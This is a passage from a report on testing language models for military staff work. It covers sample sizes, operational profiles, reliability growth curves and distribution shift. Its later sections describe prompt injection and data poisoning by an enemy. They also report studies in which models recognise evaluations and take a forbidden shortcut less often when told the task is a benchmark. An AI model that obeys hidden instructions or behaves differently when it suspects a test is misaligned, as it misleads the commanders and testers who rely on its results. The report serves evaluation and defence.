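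Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. If experts have time to score 1,000 answers, one answer to each of 1,000 questions gives half the margin of error of ten answers to each of 100 questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier, because that changes the model's behaviour. An operational test should use the same temperature as the fielded version.

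### The operational profile

A failure rate also depends on what people ask. The operational profile lists the types of task expected in use and the share of each. The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = sum of (share × failure rate) over all task types

Suppose a headquarters uses a model for three kinds of work:

| Task type | Failure rate | Share in peacetime logs | Share in a wartime exercise |
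|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine messages | 1% | 60% | 20% |
| Summarising reports | 2% | 30% | 40% |
| Assessing enemy intentions | 12% | 10% | 40% |

The same model has an overall failure rate of 2.4 percent with the peacetime shares and 5.8 percent with the exercise shares. Testers who used the peacetime profile to certify the model for war would understate its failure rate by more than half.

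Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to predict it in one environment from tests in another. Testers can at least report the failure rate for each task type, so that a commander with a different mix of tasks can recalculate the overall rate. This assumes that tasks of each type are about as hard in the commander's work as they were in the test.

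Each type then needs enough tasks of its own. If testers draw 230 tasks in the peacetime proportions, only 23 will be assessments of enemy intentions. Even if the model passes all 230, its failure rate on those assessments could be almost 10 percent. Testers should therefore draw extra tasks from the types where errors do most harm, and use the profile's shares only to calculate the overall rate.

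Logs, exercises and doctrine could all be used to estimate each task's share of requests, but each has gaps. Usage logs record what people typed, mistakes included, but peacetime logs contain few wartime requests. Also, if officers learn that a model is bad at grid references, they'll stop asking for them, and the task will disappear from the logs. Exercises produce requests made under pressure, but in proportions that depend on whoever wrote the scenario. Doctrine lists the documents a staff must produce, but not how often an officer will want help with each. It would be sensible to start with logs from exercises, use doctrine to find missing tasks, and correct the shares once the model is in the field.

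### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers ran into the limits of this kind of testing long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

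Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion, also in 1993. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a billion failure-free hours, they would need either a billion hours of testing or very strong grounds for confidence beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability.

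A test with no failures becomes less useful for telling two failure rates apart as those rates get lower. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a model is to pass all 520 prompts at different failure rates. A clean run is about 14 times likelier at a rate of 0.5 percent than at 1 percent, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times likelier at 0.05 percent than at 0.1 percent, so testers would learn almost nothing about which of those rates was right.

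Butler and Finelli found one exception, in which even extreme reliability may be measurable because a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run them quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days of testing. The exception is relevant to language models because a staff officer might ask a model a few questions an hour, while testers can run thousands overnight. But they also warned that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. To show a 99.99 percent success rate, testers need 23,025 passes. At 15 minutes each, scoring them would take one expert about three years.

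Most staff uses need only success rates that testing can demonstrate. A model that drafts messages, searches reports or suggests flaws in a plan can be useful with a success rate of 95 to 99 percent if officers check its work. Testers can demonstrate rates of 99.9 percent or higher for tasks that software can grade, such as converting grid references. For intelligence assessments that experts must read, 99.9 percent is close to the highest rate that testers can practically demonstrate.

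A model that decided by itself whether an approaching aircraft was hostile would need far more testing than is practical. Suppose an air defence force makes 100 such decisions a day and will accept a 10 percent chance of one or more mistakes in a year. The failure rate must be below about three in a million, and testers would need roughly 800,000 passes in independent, realistic encounters to show this. Unsupervised weapon release and warning of nuclear attack are beyond the practical limit of testing for the same reason.

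Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such extreme reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower failure rate, the engineers had to add separate protection. For a targeting model, a simple program could provide that protection by comparing every proposed target with a list of protected sites. An officer's review also helps, but if the model is wrong 1 percent of the time and the officer catches 60 percent of the errors, errors still get through 0.4 percent of the time.

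### Ways to need fewer tasks

Combinatorial coverage reduces the number of conditions testers must try. For 20 factors with two levels each, eight well-chosen tasks can include every possible pair of settings. With three factors, four tasks are enough:

| Task | Document | Wording | False claim in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean text | Plain | No |
| 2 | Clean text | Jargon | Yes |
| 3 | Poor scan | Plain | Yes |
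| 4 | Poor scan | Jargon | No |

The method assumes that one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. If the model fails only when a poor scan, jargon and a false claim occur together, these four tasks will miss that failure. Repeated runs are useful because the model could easily pass once on a combination that makes it fail half the time. The method also can't give a failure rate, since the tasks don't follow the operational profile.

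The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for the test directorate, describes CODEX, a tool that grew out of work for Project Maven and shows which combinations of features are missing from a dataset. In the centre's experiments, models performed more erratically on combinations missing from their training data. The centre leaves language models to future work. The method may suit language models better than image classifiers, because a tester can write a question with the right features instead of searching for a suitable photograph.

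Bayesian pooling uses earlier test results as a starting point. Suppose the previous version passed 400 independent tasks without a failure, and testers count each as half a task for the new version. If they otherwise treat all failure rates as equally likely, they would need 29 consecutive passes from the new version to be 90 percent sure that it succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. Without the old results, they would need 229.

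Testing the new version on fewer tasks is justified only if the two versions are alike. If retraining has raised the failure rate to 3 percent, the new version still has a 41 percent chance of passing 29 tasks in a row, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of passing 229. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products, so counting old results at half weight would be a matter of judgment. Testers should publish the weight they chose and show how the result changes without the old data.

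When software can mark the answers, testers can also concentrate on the inputs most likely to make the model fail. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models about 100,000 variations of each of several school mathematics problems. On one problem, 82 percent of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, the base for EdgeRunner's model, involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers' method learns where failures occur, samples more heavily there, and gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. Testers could try this with grid references or fuel calculations. It would be much harder to use on free-form assessments because it requires a way to vary the inputs systematically and enough failures to learn from.

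Testers can save expert time by combining cheap tests with a few expensive ones. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried this in simulations of a self-driving car's vision system. A mixed plan needed 17 tests, compared with ten when using only the most realistic simulation, but cost 63 percent less. For a language model, the mix might be several thousand tasks marked by software, a few hundred scored by experts, and one trial with brigade staffs. This approach depends on knowing how well the software's marks predict the experts' scores and the results of the brigade trial. Testers can check this by having experts rescore some software-marked tasks and by including some of those tasks in the trial.

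## Can reliability growth tracking work on a model that keeps being retrained?

Reliability growth tracking can guide the developers of a retrained model and warn testers when an update has gone badly wrong. It can't show how reliable the newest version is, because one training update can change the failure rate in ways that earlier results don't predict. Weapon programs use the method because testing is expensive. Engineers test a vehicle, find out why it broke down, fix the cause and resume testing. They then fit a curve to all the failures, which lets them use early results as well as recent ones. Testers of a language model who need 230 passes to demonstrate a 99 percent success rate would also want to reuse some results from the previous version.

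### From aircraft parts to a Pentagon handbook

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published failure records for several complex aircraft accessories. He plotted total failures against total test time, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. If the line's slope is 0.5, a part that fails 10 times in its first 100 hours will have failed only 20 times by 400 hours. The slowdown makes sense because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the early fixes bring the largest gains.

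Larry Crow restated Duane's line as a probability model in 1974, which let analysts calculate how uncertain their estimates were. The Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity popularised it, and it became the standard growth model in American defence programs, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). The Pentagon's handbook on reliability growth, MIL-HDBK-189, first appeared in 1981 and covers planning how much testing a program needs, tracking the reliability reached so far, and projecting what further fixes will achieve. In 2011 the Army ordered its largest programs to put a planning curve in their test plans and development contracts.

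### The power-law curve

Crow's model is a power law:

expected failures by exposure t = λt^β

Exposure is hours or miles for a truck and tasks for a language model. The constant λ sets the scale, and β sets the shape. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. If it is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. For a test that ends at exposure T, with N failures at exposures t₁, t₂ and so on, the estimates are:

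β = N / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

current failure rate = βN/T

Suppose a model works through 1,000 tasks, its developers make a fix after each failure, and it fails at tasks 15, 40, 90, 160, 260, 390, 540, 720 and 900. Dividing 1,000 by each of these task numbers and taking the natural logarithms gives nine values that add up to 15.0, so β is 9/15.0, or 0.60. The current failure rate is 0.60 × 9/1,000, or 5.4 per 1,000 tasks, which is one in 185. A plain average would give a higher rate, nine per 1,000, because it includes failures from faults the developers have since fixed.

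But with only nine failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for β is wide, from about 0.27 to 1.05, so the data don't quite rule out that the model hasn't improved at all.

The developers now retrain the model, and the new version fails six times in the next 100 tasks. The curve predicts 9 × (1.1^0.60 − 1), or about 0.53 failures. If the curve still held, six or more failures would occur only about twice in 100,000 cases, so it no longer describes the system. That calculation treats the fitted curve as exact, but a more cautious one leads to the same conclusion. Even if the failure rate had been constant, six or more of the 15 failures would fall in the last 100 tasks only about once in 700 cases. Testers should still check that the six failures are separate, because one misread map could cause all of them.

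Refitting the curve to all 1,100 tasks would hide the problem. If the six new failures are evenly spaced, the fit gives a β of 0.93, which still indicates reliability growth. It also puts the current failure rate at about 13 per 1,000 tasks, when the new version is failing at about 60 per 1,000.

### How defence programs used and misused the curves

A National Research Council panel judged each use of growth models separately. It accepted them for planning, since little is known about a system before development starts and a program can take its β from similar systems. In the panel's example of a planning curve, the developers aim for 90 hours between failures by the end of developmental testing. They expect 81 hours in the operational test, which may expose new faults, and the requirement is 65 hours.

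The panel also accepted the models for tracking current reliability, provided that analysts checked the assumptions. It suspected that many analysts didn't, and that the models often "serve merely as curve fitting mechanisms", in which case ordinary regression would probably do just as well. It didn't support using the models to forecast reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would regularly show that the forecasts fail beyond the very near future. Some programs departed from their plans almost at once. The panel found that a system's first developmental test too often produced far more failures than the planners had expected.

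One of the panel's theoretical objections applies directly to language models. Under the power law, reliability improves continuously during testing, even when nobody is changing the system, but real reliability improves in steps, as developers make fixes. If developers retrain a model after every 500 tasks, the model doesn't change between updates, so its failure rate on a steady mix of tasks stays the same.

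The panel was more critical of growth models for software in general, finding them of "at best, limited use" for predicting reliability, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. It recommended that whenever a growth model's assumptions are in doubt, programs test how much their conclusions depend on the choice of growth model.

### A software patch and a training update

Fixing a mapping program that swaps two digits of a grid reference may take a few lines of code. The fix can still break something else, but testers can find the parts of the program that use those lines and rerun the tests for those parts. The rest of the code is the same as when they last tested it.

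A training update meant to correct a mistake in a language model changes weights that the model uses for everything it writes, so nobody can list the outputs that will stay the same. Summaries may become longer or refusals rarer, and fine-tuning can weaken unrelated abilities. Some developers train only a small set of added weights, but the model usually uses those for every answer too.

The repair may also be narrower than it looks. Developers often add failed cases to the training data, and *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) warns that a retrained model can memorise them. The retrained model should therefore be tested on failed cases that developers kept out of the retraining. If a model has misread 40 grid references, developers might train on 20 and hold back the other 20. If the retrained model then gets all of the first 20 right but only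 eight of the others, the retraining has repaired 40 percent of the fault.

Reliability engineers call this share the fix effectiveness factor. Hall (2008) used it to project the reliability of systems tested in pass-or-fail trials. A second growth model common in Pentagon programs, which treats each fault separately, also depends on it:

failure rate after fixes = rate from untreated faults + Σ (1 − d) × rate from each treated fault

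Here d is the fix effectiveness factor. If a model fails on 10 tasks in 1,000, and 8 of those failures come from grid references, a perfect fix would leave 2. With a d of 0.4, the rate would be 2 + 0.6 × 8, or 6.8 per 1,000. Weapon programs take d from expert judgment or past experience, but a team fine-tuning a new base model has little relevant experience. The formula also has no term for faults that the update creates, so the true rate may be higher than 6.8.

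The power law also assumes that the system remains the same system as it is modified. A truck with a new gearbox still has its old engine, so the test hours on that engine still count. Two versions fine-tuned from the same base model may also be similar enough for some old evidence to count. Changing the base model replaces all the weights, though the instructions and documents may stay the same. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that witnesses said an AI system's performance could change significantly with every update. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, ties any claim about reliability to a full configuration, including the weights, instructions, filters and routing of requests.

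### How the curve can improve while the model gets worse

A growth curve is only meaningful if the operational profile stays constant. If officers gradually stop giving a model the tasks it does badly, its failure rate will fall even if nobody retrains it.

Someone also has to notice the failures. An officer can miss a wrong date in a tidy summary far more easily than a driver can miss a breakdown. Zhao describes research by Zhou and colleagues on three families of language models. Versions trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, and people overlooked some of the errors.

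Suppose an old version gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000 and users report 16 of them, while a new version gives 30 and users report 12. Recorded failures have fallen by a quarter, but real failures have risen by half. According to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), companies that deploy language models for long tasks see a similar pattern, in which completion rates and response times stay normal while output quality declines. Points on a growth curve should therefore come from expert-graded answers, or a random sample of them, and not from user complaints alone.

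Changing the graders can also change the reliability growth curve. If testers replace the model judge between versions, they should have the new judge regrade a sample of the old answers. Otherwise they can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a more lenient judge.

The number of faults fixed is a poor substitute for the failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

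The 800 findings from the clinicians' pilot are a weak measure of reliability growth, because a developer could fix 700 of them and make little difference to a doctor who never writes the prompts that produced them. Deliberate fault-hunting is worth doing, but its results belong on the growth curve only if testers weight them by how often such prompts occur in use.

### Growth models fitted to AI systems

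The most substantial public attempt to fit growth models to AI uses self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars to report disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver needs to take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses 479 disengagements by 482 cars from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. It models each car's failures as a rate per thousand miles, which can change over time, multiplied by the distance the car drove.

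They tried three standard curves from software engineering and a flexible curve that can follow almost any trend. No single standard curve was best for all four companies. The flexible curve fitted better for every company except Zoox, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. All the standard curves were statistically acceptable for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, but none followed Pony AI's record well. In Pony AI's first 200 days, all the disengagements came from two cars that had driven very little.

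Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, refitted the same data with a simpler model that assumes a steady percentage change each month:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles, whole period | Trend found by Hong and colleagues, per 1,000 miles | Monthly change found by Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | About 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1%, could be zero |
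| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 0.2 to about 0.05 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 10 to about 0.1 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | Flat at about 0.6 | +0.8%, could be zero |

The two analyses differ on Waymo, the company with the most data. Its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a standard model of independent failures allows. Once Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to match, the monthly change could have been anything from a 5 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. They concluded that, to be honest about the data, they should keep monitoring and not report progress. Language model failures that cluster by scenario would need the same correction.

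These results are encouraging for growth tracking because two of the four companies improved measurably under both analyses while presumably updating their software repeatedly. But the reports didn't identify the software version behind each disengagement, so the curves average over many updates and can't show whether a particular one made the software worse. Disengagements also depend on the driver's judgment, so the count leaves out any dangerous manoeuvre the driver failed to notice, and a company could improve its figures by telling drivers to intervene later.

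*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which Faddi and colleagues attacked an image classifier with subtly altered pictures and then retrained it on such pictures. The classifier's accuracy dropped, recovered and then improved. A single power law can't describe this pattern, because the failure rate in a power law can only rise or only fall. The researchers instead used models that include the strength of the attack and the training settings.

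Researchers have also modelled how errors spread inside an AI system. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes injecting errors into the linked stages of a simulated system and recording what follows. Pan and colleagues report that, in earlier work of this kind on self-driving cars, models that treated the parts as independent fitted worse than one in which an error in one part could trigger errors in others. A staff assistant has a similar structure. If its search program retrieves an outdated manual, the language model may repeat the error and a filter may then pass it. Testers need to decide in advance whether to count this as one failure or three.

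Pan and colleagues found no public data on language model agents in the field that was suitable for a growth curve. Existing incident registries describe failures but don't record how much the systems were used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The armed forces could collect better data. A log for a model in a headquarters would need to include the version, the type and number of tasks, the failures, and any later corrections. Most of these are easier to record on a government network than on a public road.

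### Separate curves and alarms

The simplest fix is to start a new curve for each base model. This keeps an old model's good results from making its replacement look more reliable than it is, but it also loses most of the saving that made growth tracking attractive. In the worked example, the first 1,000 tasks produced only nine failures, which left the estimate of β very uncertain. At 15 minutes a task, scoring them would take one expert 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. By then, a department that wants new models within 30 days of release might already have switched to a newer one.

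Separate curves for each type of failure can show that an update reduced invented citations but made wrong dates more common. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) gives a reason to expect such shifts, since user reports about open-source models moved from crashes towards subtler output errors as the models matured. In one case, the share of failures caused by software defects rose from 4.7 to 26.5 percent. These are shares of reports, not failure rates, so the number of such failures could still have fallen. If total reports had dropped from 1,000 to 150, for example, reports of failures caused by defects would have fallen from 47 to about 40.

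Splitting the data also leaves fewer failures for each curve. With three failures of one type and an estimated β of 0.6, the 95 percent interval for β would run from 0.12 to 1.45, which is too wide to show whether that type is becoming rarer. Testers would do better to keep separate curves for two or three serious types and group the rest.

A change-point test looks for a break in the failure rate instead of assuming one smooth curve. *Reliability Growth Analysis*, a textbook chapter, covers piecewise models that detect design changes this way. Since testers usually know when an update arrived, they can compare the failures before and after it. In the worked example, they might flag a change at three or more failures in the first 100 tasks. If the old curve still held, that many failures would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The version with six failures would be flagged.

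Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A version that failed twice as often as the old one would trigger that alarm only about 9 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling, and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, testers would need about 2,400 tasks, or 600 hours of expert scoring. This assumes that they know the old failure rate exactly, which they don't. If 100 tasks don't trigger the alarm, that is therefore poor evidence that the update was harmless. The method is much more practical for grid references than for intelligence assessments, because software can mark grid references, and 2,400 tasks may then take only a night.

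### Tracking the whole system

Testers can also use the curve to track failures of the whole system, including its filters, instructions and users. This fits the older meaning of reliability growth. A British reliability manual published by the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) counts improvements to operating procedures as growth, along with changes to hardware and software.

Suppose 3 percent of a model's statements are wrong and officers catch 60 percent of the errors, so 1.2 percent of its statements reach the commander with errors. A retrained version gets 4 percent wrong, but the developers have added a program that checks unit names and locations against official records and blocks half the errors. Better training has also raised the officers' catch rate to 70 percent. Only 0.6 percent of statements (4 × 0.5 × 0.3) now reach the commander with errors, half the earlier rate, even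 though the model itself makes more errors.

A growth curve also suits the checking program better than the model. The program's code stays the same when the weights change, and a programmer can patch it without affecting how the model writes. It may block a smaller share of a new model's errors, because they may be of different kinds, but it will still reject any unit that doesn't exist, whichever model produced it.

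However, a curve for the whole system can hide a decline in the model if officers work harder to catch its errors, so testers should also plot the model's own error rate. Measuring the share of errors officers catch requires a trial with planted errors, real staffs and several days, so the whole-system curve might gain only one or two data points a year. Between trials, testers would have to assume that officers catch the same share of errors from the new version as from the old one, which is doubtful if retraining has made the errors more plausible.

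## Do test results hold when missions, enemies and questions change?

An operational test predicts a model's failure rate in service only if the work in service resembles the work in the test. Peacetime testers can closely reproduce a headquarters' routine work, but a war brings unfamiliar reports, new enemy tactics and deliberate deception. Some recent models can also distinguish tests from real use, so they may perform better in tests than in service.

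### Three kinds of change

Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. For example, a model might turn each day's intelligence reports into a one-page summary for a brigade commander. Testers might have tried it in peacetime, on typed reports from trained scouts.

The inputs may change while the standard for a good summary stays the same. In the first week of a war, the model might receive translated phone messages from civilians, broken radio transcripts and photographs of handwritten notes, but its training included less of this kind of material than of its usual inputs.

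The right answer may also change while the input stays the same. If an enemy bridging regiment goes out to train every spring, the sentence "The bridging regiment has left barracks" belongs near the bottom of the summary. During a crisis it should move to the top, because the enemy may be about to cross a river. A model fine-tuned on ten years of peacetime summaries may keep putting it near the bottom.

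Finally, an enemy may alter the inputs on purpose. He could plant a false report that the regiment has returned to barracks, or leave behind a document with hidden instructions for any AI system to omit bridging units from its summary. He will look for the inputs the model handles worst, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to how the model will perform against him.

Testers have to prepare differently for each kind of change. They can collect unfamiliar reports for the test, but they must rewrite the answer key when the right answer changes, and they need an opposing team to do the tampering.

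### Same model, higher failure rate

As with the peacetime and wartime profiles, a different mix of familiar and unfamiliar tasks can more than double the overall failure rate of an unchanged model. Suppose a model fails on 2 percent of routine tasks and 15 percent of unfamiliar ones:

| Period | Routine tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
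| Peacetime | 80% | 20% | 16 + 30 = 46 | 4.6% |
| First week of war | 30% | 70% | 6 + 105 = 111 | 11.1% |

The overall rate is 2 percent plus 13 percentage points times the unfamiliar share of tasks. If the commander will accept a rate up to 5 percent, the model stays within that limit until about 23 percent of its tasks are unfamiliar.

War also brings more work. If the headquarters goes from 1,000 tasks a day to 3,000, daily failures rise from 46 to 333, and the officers who check the output have less time for each task.

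The calculation assumes that the two failure rates stay at 2 and 15 percent. They may not, because a routine task can become hard when the right answer changes, as with the bridging regiment. A strong model might also have a much smaller gap between its failure rates on routine and unfamiliar tasks, so testers need to measure both for each version.

Existing measures of readiness can miss this problem. The Pentagon rates technologies on a scale from 1 to 9, and a prototype reaches level 7 when it is demonstrated in an operational environment. A single demonstration shows only that the system works under the conditions of that day. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI system could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

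### Why testers can't fill in the gaps

Weapon testers don't have to test every condition. If an engine delivers 400 kilowatts at 0°C and 360 at 40°C, they can expect about 380 at 20°C. This interpolation works because engineers understand how heat affects engines and have good reason to expect no sudden drop between the two test points. With enough points for temperature, altitude and load, testers can map the whole operating envelope.

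The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment's *Developmental Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* explains why machine-learning test results are hard to apply to new conditions. Small variations in the input often cause "chaotic changes" in the output, and no underlying theory predicts what happens between test points.

Testers can't place questions for a language model on a scale like temperature and assume that a model that passes two of them will pass a third. It is hard to say what it would mean for one question to lie between two others. "Which bridges can carry tanks?" and "Which bridges can't carry tanks?" are almost identical but have opposite answers, while "Where could our armour get across?" asks for much the same thing as the first question in different words.

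Testers can still estimate an average failure rate for a given operational profile, but a language model's operating envelope is closer to a list of the kinds of work they sampled than to a mapped region.

Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, describes a benchmark of foreign policy decisions that Scale AI, his employer, built with CSIS. The models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. Some of that difference might be defensible, because countries have different forces and aims. But testers still can't assume that a model's advice in a scenario about one country will carry over to another. Military exercises often use invented countries, which makes the problem worse.

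In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording more directly by asking language models, in 20 different ways, whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. Wordings that worked very well on one model could do little better than guessing on another. Test questions that suited an earlier model may therefore underestimate what a newer one can do.

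Testers can write each task in several ways and report both the share of all answers that are correct and the share of tasks answered correctly in every wording. Suppose they write 200 tasks in five wordings each, and the model gets 40 of the 1,000 answers wrong. Its success rate is 96 percent, which is the figure that will interest an officer who asks each question once. But if those 40 errors fall on 24 different tasks, the model answered only 88 percent of the tasks correctly in every wording. For the other 12 percent, whether the model answers correctly may depend on how the user words the question.

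Repeated tuning can also narrow the range of conditions in which a system works well. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe. If developers keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse on terrain it was trained on but never tested on. A staff model that developers tune after every European exercise could similarly get worse at Pacific tasks while its European scores kept improving.

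### Events after the training data ends

A language model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model on 1 September, gives a cutoff of June 2026. So on the day of its release, the model could draw information about a war that began in July only from documents or a search. A military version would be further out of date by the time developers had fine-tuned it and officials had approved it.

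Without such documents, the right response to a question about that war is "I don't know". Anthropic reports that on factual questions without reference material, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Those questions weren't specifically about recent events, but a model that is more willing to answer may also be more likely to give an outdated answer.

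Retrieval helps by supplying new documents, but these often contradict the old ones and each other. In WARBENCH, such contradictions hurt even the best model's performance. Testers should date every question and report results separately for questions from before and after the cutoff, with and without the document store.

### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

Survivability includes resuming the mission after an attack, so testers should attack the model's inputs and then time the staff's recovery.

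Developers will want to retrain the model on fresh reports from the war, and the enemy may have planted some of them. The National Academies warn that corrupted or poisoned data could significantly reduce performance, and that an undetected attack would be particularly serious. The damage may be confined to one subject and hard to see in an overall score. If questions about bridging units make up 1 percent of a test and a poisoned model gets all of them wrong, its overall failure rate rises by at most one percentage point. Testers should therefore report results by subject and keep a set of questions whose answers were established before the suspect data arrived. Developers also need a record of where each training document came from, so they can remove a bad batch and retrain.

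Instructions hidden in a document work immediately. This attack, called prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives its orders and documents as one stream of text and may treat a sentence in a document as an order.

The newest models resist prompt injection better than older ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of instructions hidden in material models read. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reported, but it is more likely than previous models to follow some kinds of malicious instruction.

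These results come from general-purpose models. Fine-tuning could weaken a model's resistance to the attacks, and a small model that fits on a laptop may have had less resistance to begin with, so testers need to repeat the attacks on the military version.

Even a low success rate may be too high, because an enemy can try many times. If each hidden instruction has an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, and the enemy gets 200 documents into the store, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. An enemy who learned which instructions had worked would succeed more often.

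Officers may not notice when an attack succeeds. They can check a false sentence against its source, but if the model has left out the bridging regiment, they have no sentence to check. In the brigade trial, the opposing team could hide instructions in some of its false reports. The testers would record how many of these reports changed a summary, how many of those changes the officers caught, and how long the staff took to issue a corrected version.

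Callahan recommends specialised "Counter-AI" red teams that try to fool a system into breaking the laws of war or other military rules. Their findings would also give operators a guide to the system's weaknesses. But if a red team fails to fool a model in two weeks, an enemy with six months might still succeed. If the base model's weights are public, as they are for EdgeRunner's, the enemy can also practise on a copy of that model.

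### Models that recognise a test

Unlike trucks, some language models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters to operational testers because a model may behave better or worse when its input looks like a test.

Li and colleagues, including researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one conversation of each kind, a model that scored 0.89 would rate the test as more test-like 89 percent of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

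Those figures come from asking the models directly. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. The real conversations were ordinary chats and coding sessions, so the scores might be lower for military staff work, or higher if exercises are easy to spot.

Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw its highest rate so far in Meta's Muse Spark, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark named Apollo and METR, another evaluator, and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", or traps to tempt a model into misbehaving. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can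 recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones by reading the model's internal activity.

The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. Anthropic audits its models in simulated situations and uses tools that read their internal activity to look for signs of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), reports that these signs were connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticises Anthropic, fairly, for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

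Another post, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), gives a rough idea of how large the effect can be. It tested models on a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

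However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models said they were in a test, their behaviour changed little. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was sensible for a test of good conduct, which is meant to show what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

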